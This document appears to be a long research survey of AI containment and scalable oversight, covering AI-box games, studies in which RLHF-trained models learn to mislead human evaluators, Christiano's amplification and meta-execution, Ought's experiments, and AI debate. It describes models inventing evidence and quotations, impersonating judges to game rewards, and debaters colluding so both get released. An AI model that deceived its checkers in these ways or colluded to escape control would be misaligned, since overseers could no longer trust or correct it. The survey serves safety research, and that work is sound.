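The informal AI-box games did test people who knew that the other player wanted to get out. Under Yudkowsky's rules, as described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper must keep talking for two hours and loses only by knowingly agreeing to release the AI. Real bribes and threats are forbidden, and a release obtained by a trick does not count. After the early games, people offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In his account, quoted in *AI-box experiment*, he played three more times, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by another player, who credits emotional trickery. The games are weak evidence about how often an AI could persuade a determined person, because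 the transcripts are missing, the players chose to take part and Yudkowsky's volunteers approached him. They also provide little evidence about output limits, since the gatekeeper had to listen for two hours and nobody compared long messages with short ones. Nor did they test whether a gatekeeper would approve a harmful plan that looked harmless, because tricks did not count.

### Wrong answers that win approval

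Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The weakness of this method is that a wrong answer that looks right earns the same reward as a right answer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the programs on tests of their own. After training, the models' outputs were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators approved many more of the wrong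 ones.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a scoring model built for the task | 41 percent | 65 percent |
| Questions, with a general scoring model | 47 percent | 70 percent |
| Programs | 30 percent | 48 percent |

The trained models made up evidence, quoted the passage selectively and gave wrong but consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and the evaluators made more mistakes on them despite spending slightly longer on each one (558 seconds instead of 540).

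The programming task shows how a flaw can end up where the checker is weakest without any hostile intent. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 percent of the full set.

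Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. They also found that the scoring models never saw the passages. A model that has no way to learn to answer correctly can still learn to sound correct. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

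Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with a newer model, complete passages and room for the model to reason. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the tests on human evaluators. They still consider the general risk plausible but think the original figures are probably much too high.

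Their criticism undermines the 2024 paper as evidence about what normal training does to a model. It does less damage to the finding that matters most for a checker. Evaluators who had the passages in front of them approved more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right than from one that had not. An Oracle whose goal was approval would have a reason to learn the same skill, however its developers trained it. The evidence is still limited to 45 people working under a time limit.

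### Whether a word limit removes persuasion or reasons

A word limit takes away some of an AI's power to persuade. It also slows the rate at which the AI makes claims, which gives the checker a better chance of keeping up. If she needs ten minutes to look up each claim, checking the 37 claims in a conversation with an unrestricted AI would take her more than six hours, while checking the limited AI's twelve would take two. Participants in the 2026 political experiments had about 14 minutes and didn't have to look anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left them less opportunity to argue back.

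The opposing view is that a checker needs the Oracle's reasons in order to refuse its advice. The water authority's engineers have nothing to contradict if the Oracle answers only "B", but if it answers "B, because the valley floor is granite", an engineer who has drilled there and found limestone knows that something is wrong. Each additional claim is another chance to catch a dishonest adviser. If 5 of an Oracle's 37 claims are false and the checker looks up ten at random, she will find at least one false claim about 81 percent of the time.

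That calculation helps only if the Oracle has to say something false. Asking for reasons therefore protects better against false statements than against omissions. The Oracle could recommend the hospital plan with 37 true statements and leave out the shared oxygen depot, and looking up all 37 would not reveal the problem. Even a false statement may be hard to identify if the argument is too tangled for anyone to find the faulty step.

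Removing reasons also weakens honest advice. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to argue without facts, it lost about two thirds of its ability to correct false beliefs. An honest Oracle warning the city about its oxygen supply would have the same handicap if it could only say "no".

The experiments support a word limit most strongly when the checker has to decide in one sitting and can't look anything up, because people in that position were nearly as likely to be persuaded by false claims as by true ones. They provide much less evidence about a hospital board with two months, its own engineers and access to the suppliers' records. Such a board could make good use of a long explanation, but nobody has tested whether it would also be harder to mislead.

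The effect of a limit also depends on what the checker does when she has no reasons to examine. If the hospital rejects every recommendation it can't test or explain, a one-word answer can't persuade anyone to follow a harmful plan, but the hospital will also reject good advice. If the Oracle has been right for five years and the staff now routinely follow its answers, they are likely to follow a one-word answer too, and they will have no explanation to check for mistakes.

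## Limiting what the checker reads at one time

Another option is to let the AI write as much as it needs to but show each checker only a tiny piece. A hospital board could divide the 200-step plan among thousands of checkers, each of whom would answer one small question about it without seeing the rest. If persuasion takes many words, no checker would read enough to be persuaded.

Paul Christiano developed this idea as part of a larger plan called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question with the help of many AI assistants that behave as that person would. Developers then train a new AI to do alone what the whole group did, and copies of it become the assistants for the next round. Each round should produce a more capable AI that still has the person's good intentions.

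### Inputs that corrupt a reader

Christiano worries that some inputs, which he calls attacks, could turn even a careful, well-meaning reader against the people she is helping. An attack might be a threat, a trick or an unreasonably compelling argument. An AI that learned to imitate the reader would have the same weaknesses, and an AI that searched hard for ways to win her approval would probably find them.

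Adding readers protects against random failures but not against attacks. If two readers each go wrong on one day in a million, and their failures are independent, both go wrong on the same day only once in a trillion days, so requiring them to agree is a good safeguard. But an argument that corrupts one copy of a reader will corrupt every copy that reads it. William Saunders, who later worked on experiments testing part of Christiano's plan, added that a corrupted copy could spread the attack by including it in messages to the others.

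Christiano therefore took on the problem of "security amplification", which means combining readers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

### Breaking questions into simpler ones

His solution depends on a measure of how complex a question is. Imagine asking someone to make up a question at random, and let µ(Q) be the probability that they come up with question Q. The complexity of Q is

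k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits and equals the selection pressure an attacker would need to find that question among random ones.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one reader, and k⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to break down further. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If so, the group can break any question as complex as an attack into pieces too simple to be attacks. Developers could then build a group out of such groups and repeat the process, and the simplest attack would become more complex each time, until no attacker could find one.

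The pieces have to be simpler than the whole, which isn't true of every way of dividing a question. Christiano supposes that a person making up random questions spends half the time thinking of a larger question and then picking one of the smaller questions that would come up in answering it. If each larger question Qᵢ has N smaller ones, a smaller question Q′ that comes up in several of them satisfies

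µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The question "When did this happen?" could come up in deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose 1,024 larger questions lead to the same smaller one, each larger question has a complexity of 40 bits, and N is 16. The sum is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁵, so the smaller question has a complexity of at most 35 bits. If only one larger question led to it, the formula would allow up to 45 bits, and splitting the larger question might not have simplified it. With 16 pieces, the formula guarantees simplification only if each piece leaves out more than about 5 bits of information about the original question. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

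### Handling text that nobody reads

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for working in small pieces. A reader receives a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where the brackets stand for content she can't see. She can ask a question about x or pass x to another reader without looking at it. Some readers see single words and answer questions about them, and others combine the answers to work out what the sentence means.

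Christiano gives the example of a reader who fails whenever she encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, she might work on a sentence containing that phrase without seeing those words together. She could still think of the phrase by accident, so he suggests that readers choose their wording partly at random to stop an attacker from steering them toward it.

The hospital's checkers could work the same way. One might receive the question "Does date [a] come before date [b]?", where [a] is the date the generators are delivered and [b] is the date intensive care moves. She could answer correctly without knowing that the question was about a hospital, and no sentence in the plan could frighten or flatter her. But another checker would first have to realise that those two dates needed comparing.

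Arguments are harder because somebody has to decide whether they are sound. A reader might be asked "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and have to answer from general rules instead of her reaction to the full text. Christiano hopes that a misleading argument will stop being convincing when readers examine the steps that led them to accept it. He concedes that an attacker might find an argument that stays convincing at every level of examination, which would limit how secure his method could be, but he finds it very hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that would do so.

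### How many inputs people can test

If readers only ever see small pieces, people can look for attacks among those pieces beforehand. Christiano calculated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. He thought that deliberately choosing suspicious questions would uncover attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so those two million tests could uncover as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random ones.

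He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ inputs (about 27 bits) not to contain an attack and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He did not know where between them attacks would begin to appear. Both figures are intuitions rather than experimental results, and they assume a thoughtful reader whom others have briefed on the known dangers.

Saunders converted them into more familiar inputs.

| Kind of input | Roughly 10⁸ possibilities | Roughly 10³⁰ possibilities |
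|---|---|---|
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

His figures for typical English imply less than 3 bits per word, while Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character implies about 6. At Shannon's rate, the range would be 4 to 17 words. Readers could see longer phrases if only the most common ones were permitted, but anyone with something unusual to say would have to split it up.

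Testing every one of 10⁸ inputs at Christiano's pace would take 500 people one year, which a government or a large company could afford. Testing 10³⁰ would take 5 × 10²⁴ person-years. This testing is much safer than sending random messages to an Oracle's users, since the testers control nothing important and an attack that works on one of them does limited damage.

### The reader as a lookup table

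In 2018 Saunders noticed that people were discussing two quite different versions of Christiano's plan. In one, the checker has between 15 minutes and a day to study an input, reads as much of it as she can and handles requests in ordinary language. Saunders called her a high-bandwidth overseer. In the other version, a low-bandwidth overseer can take in only inputs from a finite set. This limit covers the original question and every answer from her assistants, so an attack can't reach her through those answers.

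If the set of possible inputs is finite, developers can record the person's response to each one and then replace her with the resulting table. For 10⁸ inputs, the table would have a hundred million entries. It would always give the same answer to the same input, so tests of it would remain valid, whereas a person's answers can change with her mood or health.

Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could perform a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could. Little of the person remains in such a system, so the copies' collective intelligence has to come from the rules for dividing questions and combining answers. In his view, people would have to work out explicitly how to reason before an AI could learn it from a low-bandwidth overseer, while a high-bandwidth overseer could pass on her common sense by example. He became more nervous about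 the plan once he understood that Christiano placed most of his hopes in the low-bandwidth version.

### Skills that need the whole input

Wei Dai, one of the winners of Armstrong's Oracle contest, used translation to illustrate what a low-bandwidth overseer loses. An expert translator can understand a sentence, but she can't explain everything she knows about the language. She can draw on much of that knowledge only when she sees the sentence in context. A group in which nobody reads the whole sentence can't use that knowledge.

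Christiano accepted this loss. He expected the group to translate less well as the pieces got smaller, until it might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped the group could still learn to use dictionaries, databases and human experts safely, and that enough copies of such a limited reader could eventually work out almost anything. Whether they could is the "universality" question, which he considered open.

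At Wei Dai's request, Christiano sketched how a group might interpret an ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The group would try each of the 19 ways to split the sentence in two, list plausible meanings for both halves, and judge how well each pair of meanings fitted together. It would then repeat the process on each half. Christiano admitted that finding the less obvious meaning would take a much deeper search, and he wasn't sure the group could manage it without searching a very large collection of texts.

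This indirect approach can be harder than the original task. Existing programs had learned to translate from examples, but Wei Dai knew of none that had learned to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that ability. Similarly, in his chemistry example, a program may learn to predict a property of a molecule directly, while a group that worked in explicit steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that his method fails if the smaller tasks are much harder to learn than the whole one, but he thought the group could look for whatever pattern the program had found, without simulating the physics.

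Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about whether decomposition would work for recognising images. Christiano expected it to, partly because of a game in which two debaters narrow their dispute to a single pixel. Wei Dai replied that people can reliably tell similar faces apart without being able to explain how they differ, so the group would have no smaller questions to ask.

### Harmless steps and harmful results

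The rules for dividing a task have to be safe as well. Suppose a group asks what action its user wants. It might divide this into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but together they lead the group to pursue its own estimate of the user's values as effectively as it can. If the estimate is wrong, the group may do something the user would have forbidden. Christiano, who gives this example, concludes that people need to understand which kinds of goal-seeking cause trouble before they can rely on the method.

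Wei Dai doubted that small pieces contain enough information to avoid such mistakes. A helpful assistant relies on a broad sense of what people want, when to ask for clarification and how to leave the user in control. Much of this, like a translator's knowledge, is hard to put into words, so he expected the divided version to take requests too literally. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive, because he wanted AIs to help as well as their abilities allowed, without having to reach a fixed level of skill at understanding people.

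In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good members don't guarantee good behaviour from the group as a whole. He compares the group to a room full of kind people who carry out a computer program by hand. Their kindness can't affect what the program does if none of them understands it. He also imagines members who can each learn algebra in their one day of work, but who together design something using an advanced mathematical method. No member could tell whether the design served a good or evil purpose.

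Christiano agreed that well-meaning members can carry out a harmful search for solutions without knowing it. But he argued that a group turns harmful because some process within it selects for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak members who contained no such process and to combine them without creating one. Yudkowsky did not see how the group could become much more intelligent under that restriction. They also disagreed about whether people could divide difficult thinking into small tasks, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment.

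### What became of the proposal

Other researchers doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer could keep up with less restricted AIs. One was evhub, who wrote *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Wei Dai recalled that Christiano himself had been evenly split between the low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth versions.

Wei Dai also suggested having a high-bandwidth group design a low-bandwidth overseer. The group would face fewer inputs than if it did all the work, so it would be less exposed to attacks. Another commenter objected that if an attack did get through, the corrupted group could hide it in the design and corrupt the people who inspected it.

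In 2016, Christiano described meta-execution as a plausible route to security amplification. He later added a note to that essay saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but it was now clear that meta-execution could not work on its own. A reader who later searched LessWrong for either term found one passing mention in the previous three years.

### Ought's experiments

The research organisation Ought tested whether people could solve problems when each of them saw little of the whole. Its web application, Relay, gave each person a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, before the next person took over (Ought, 2018). Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers worked this way on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each passed their code and notes to the next person, who had to work out what to do next.

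The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, or about seven turns per problem, so many problems may not have received enough time. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of an error in one line of code that no player found in a ten-minute turn. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading the notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

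A later experiment was closer to the checker's job. Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Each expert supported the claim with quotations from the review, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations. A second expert chose quotations to undermine each step of the argument. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges assessed every step, and the claim passed only if all its steps did.

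| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 percent |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 percent |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 percent |

Rejecting every claim would have given about 51 percent correct verdicts. Dividing the argument into smaller claims helped the judges reject false ones, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Even these results overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers chose the passing score for each row after seeing the data. With another reasonable passing score, the version with smaller claims gave only 59 percent correct verdicts. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

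Ought examined nine false claims that passed under that second score. In eight of them, the judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, but the evidence was scattered through the text and the opposing expert could not fit it into a short quotation. The hospital's checkers would face the same difficulty with the shared oxygen depot, because the piece in front of them would contain nothing false.

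Owain Evans says this work aims to find out whether iterated amplification, debate and similar methods are viable. It used only human participants and no machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about how well current AIs could divide up a task. The pieces were also much larger than Christiano had in mind. A 200-character quotation carries about 200 bits at Shannon's rate, twice the size Christiano considered unsafe, and a judge often read several. If judges who read that much still missed the context, readers limited to 27 bits would depend even more on someone else asking the right question.

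## Debate: reducing a long argument to one short dispute

Debate gives a second AI the job of asking the right question and rewards it for doing so. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human checker decides which of them gave the most useful true information.

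Suppose Alice defends the 200-step hospital plan. Bob can attack just one step by saying that both oxygen suppliers fill their tankers at the same depot, which the board can confirm with two phone calls. If Alice replies that the hospital has a reserve tank, the dispute moves to whether the tank exists. The board can ignore the other steps, because Bob would have attacked one of them if it had given him a better chance of winning.

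A complete case for the plan would contain every objection, every reply and every reply to a reply. A debate follows only one line through these. If both AIs always choose their strongest move, the outcome of that line is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end.

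Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Neither AI has to lie, since both may give the same answer. An AI can win by exposing one false statement, even if its opponent made several others that sounded convincing.

### The single-pixel game

In one version of the game, the debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the checker can't. Each debater may show the checker only one pixel per game and can't lie about its colour.

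Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle she has drawn is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says the picture shows a dog in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to lie about those places too. The area in dispute keeps shrinking until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel.

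A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million pixels, so identifying one takes about 20 bits, and its colour typically takes another 24. The decisive evidence is therefore about 44 bits from a file of 24 million bits. But the checker also hears the whole conversation, so the debaters output far more than 44 bits in total.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later. Wei Dai's objection about similar faces also applies here, because the honest player has to be able to say which details identify the picture.

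### What perfect debaters could settle

The theory models the human checker as a computer that can do only quick calculations. If one AI supplies evidence, this computer can settle questions in NP by checking it. If a second AI can object to the evidence, the computer can settle harder questions, such as whether a player has a move that no reply can beat. Each further turn adds another layer of objection.

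When the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose that Alice claims 170. She has to say how many are no greater than 500, and she correctly answers 95. That commits her to 75 in the upper half, where there are really 73, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice then splits that range, and after about ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The checker only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime. For all numbers of up to 100 binary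 digits, the dispute would take about 100 splits, while testing every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real AIs to achieve as much. The halving method also fails for forecasts that involve chance. Alice could describe a hospital move in which each delay and breakdown is plausible by itself but the combination is extremely unlikely, and Bob would find no single event to challenge.

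### How many bits the checker reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the checker has to read. Imagine a calculation as a spreadsheet in which every cell contains a 0 or a 1, worked out from two other cells by a fixed rule. Alice fills in the whole sheet. Bob either accepts it or names a cell that does not follow from its two inputs. The checker reads the cell's number, then looks up Alice's value for that cell and the values of its inputs. If the sheet has s cells, she reads at most

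log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a sheet of about a million cells, this comes to 23 bits, which is less than the 27 bits that Christiano felt fairly safe showing to a low-bandwidth overseer.

If the answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 bits for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for any problem that debate can settle efficiently.

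These results assume all-powerful debaters, a checker who never makes a mistake, and a calculation whose rules everyone agreed on beforehand. The debate may still be enormous, since Alice has to write out a million cells. No such spreadsheet exists for judging whether a hospital plan is good, and in ordinary prose 23 bits are only a few words.

### The first experiment and later tests with people

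In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The judge was a small image-recognition program that saw only four or six pixels of each digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move.

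| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change the false answer | Debate, liar must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 percent correct | 59.7 percent | 85.2 percent |
| 6 | 59.4 percent correct | 74.4 percent | 88.9 percent |

The last column somewhat overstates how much debate helps, because the judge there chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best. In the middle column the judge still chose among all ten, and debate helped by 11 to 15 points. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not point to the blank space at the top of a 4 to prove it was not a 9.

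Many later experiments used reading tests in which the debaters could see a text and the judge could see only quotations from it. Debate often helped in these tests, perhaps because it brought hidden passages to the judge's attention. When nothing is hidden, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

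People may also favour whatever they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in a discussion, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns each of at most 100 words.

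Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. With a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not significant. The debate group had started about ten points lower, so the two groups ended only about nine points apart, and 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy of votes weighted by each person's confidence rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Confidence was generally a useful signal, and 74 percent of people who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right.

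A debate of six 100-word turns carries about 6,000 bits at 10 bits a word, so this is evidence that an opponent helps, but not that a checker can decide from a few bits.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models in place of the human checkers, with mixed results. When they gave the models no false beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent after the debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

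Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker one judged the answer. In the debates, a critic as strong as the solver could agree or disagree with the solver's answer. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer with no critic. No model had to argue for an answer it believed was false, so this was a fairer comparison than one with an adviser who has to defend a random answer.

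They measured the judges with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
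| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings that failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges tended to summarise objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The first critique gave almost all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a checker might get most of a debate's benefit from one short objection.

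Training is a harder test because the AIs learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. When the solver trained without an opponent, it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic.

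The researchers then trained the same model to also play Bob, rewarding it for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without Bob and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the true answers. The gain at the peak was small, but her accuracy did not collapse afterwards as it had without Bob.

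This worked only with an output limit. In early trials without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Caps of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but at 150 words Bob began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a cap may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

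A cap did not make Bob honest. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the critic has learned to bluff than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which involved no training.

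### What the 51.7 percent figure measures

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed as the supervised AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. It measures the gap in Elo points, as used in chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games for every one lost. With a 400-point gap in general ability, it estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time.

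The researchers first had various models debate and judge 20 questions from each of four collections, and fitted lines relating each model's skill in the debate game to its general rating. More capable models were better judges on most of the collections. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, perhaps because the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one. The researchers then used the lines to model a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every link holds, and the 51.7 percent is the calculated chance of that with the best number of links.

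A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, so the estimate is barely better than chance. The same calculation gave 9.4 to 13.5 percent for three other games, including one about finding hidden faults in code, but random play almost never wins those games. Debate's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is four or five times as effective. The models in the study differed by at most 274 points, so the result for a 400-point gap comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

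### Errors that nobody can find

Bob can expose a flaw only if he can find it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what researchers now call the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a long argument contains an error that neither debater can find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a dishonest debater can produce such an argument efficiently, while the opponent has no efficient way to refute it.

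The number that Cole factorised in 1903, 2⁶⁷ − 1, provides an example. Édouard Lucas had proved in 1876 that it is not prime, but his method did not reveal a factor. In a hypothetical debate in 1890, Alice claims that the number is prime. If she were wrong, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 12 billion. She divides that interval into 1,024 equal ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

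Alice's claim about the seventeenth range is false because the factor 193,707,721 lies there. Bob knows that at least one of her claims must be false, but neither of them can tell which. If he picks a range at random, he has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing the right one. By the time the dispute narrows to a single number, his chance is about 1 in 12 billion, so he will almost certainly challenge a true statement and lose. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because it assumes unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find the factor.

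The checker can't solve this problem by taking Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because Bob could make the same claim about 2⁶¹ − 1, which really is prime. In this case Bob could present Lucas's proof instead, but in a dispute over a hospital plan he might have only a well-founded suspicion that he can't turn into a short argument.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each of them a probability and does not have to name the false one. Alice then chooses an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the 1890 debate, Bob could give each range a 1,023-in-1,024 chance of containing no factor. Alice would not have established her conclusion, because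 it needs all 1,024 claims to be true and she could not show that any estimate was far too low.

The method assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An honest Alice could not use the same list of ranges to prove that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, because one false entry would overturn the conclusion. Li and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions but not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way.

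Their own version removes both weaknesses for the same kinds of problem. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. After 20 independent picks, the chance that he has missed every false statement is about 0.3 percent.

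If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false statement could change the result, and a random check might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob wins if he shows that her argument is that fragile.

Sometimes the smaller claims need debates of their own. With three layers and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob reaches a false statement in about one debate out of 64, so 300 debates would catch Alice about 99 percent of the time. Examining everything would mean checking 99³ statements, or nearly a million. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement only as a source of yes-or-no answers.

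Under these rules, Alice would lose if she defended a hospital plan that fails when any one of its 200 steps is wrong, even if every step were right. She would have to defend a plan with backups, such as a spare generator and a separate oxygen supply, so that one unnoticed mistake would not endanger the patients.

### If the two AIs cooperate

With a plain output limit, the checker receives a short message and has to find its flaws alone. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point them out, including omissions such as the shared oxygen depot. The opponent can also warn the checker about manipulation. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to talk a person into something dangerous, so they would keep each statement short enough that manipulation would take several, which gives the opponent time to respond.

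If Bob is secretly helping Alice, debate can be worse for the checker than no debate. The checker treats whatever Bob leaves unchallenged as settled, so he can attack a few harmless steps, lose those arguments, and make the rest of the plan look sound. She also reads more AI output, and all 6,000 bits of a 600-word debate come from what is in effect one hostile source.

The scoring discourages cooperation because only one AI can win, but only if the AIs care about winning the debate. If both would gain more from being released, Bob has no reason to object to a message that frees them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar case, in which two Oracles each supply half of a dangerous answer. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice breaking into the software so that both AIs win forever. Bob could win that debate by reporting her, but he would gain more by staying silent. Irving and colleagues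 also considered rewarding both AIs for honesty, but warned that the pair could then agree on consistent lies.

Engels and colleagues leave collusion out of their study. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing it when they told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Alice soon ignored the instruction because she could earn her reward more easily by solving the problems correctly. Bob kept inventing errors that the weakened judge believed. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because both AIs had written instructions to mislead and had not learned to do so through training.

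## Whether short answers are useful enough

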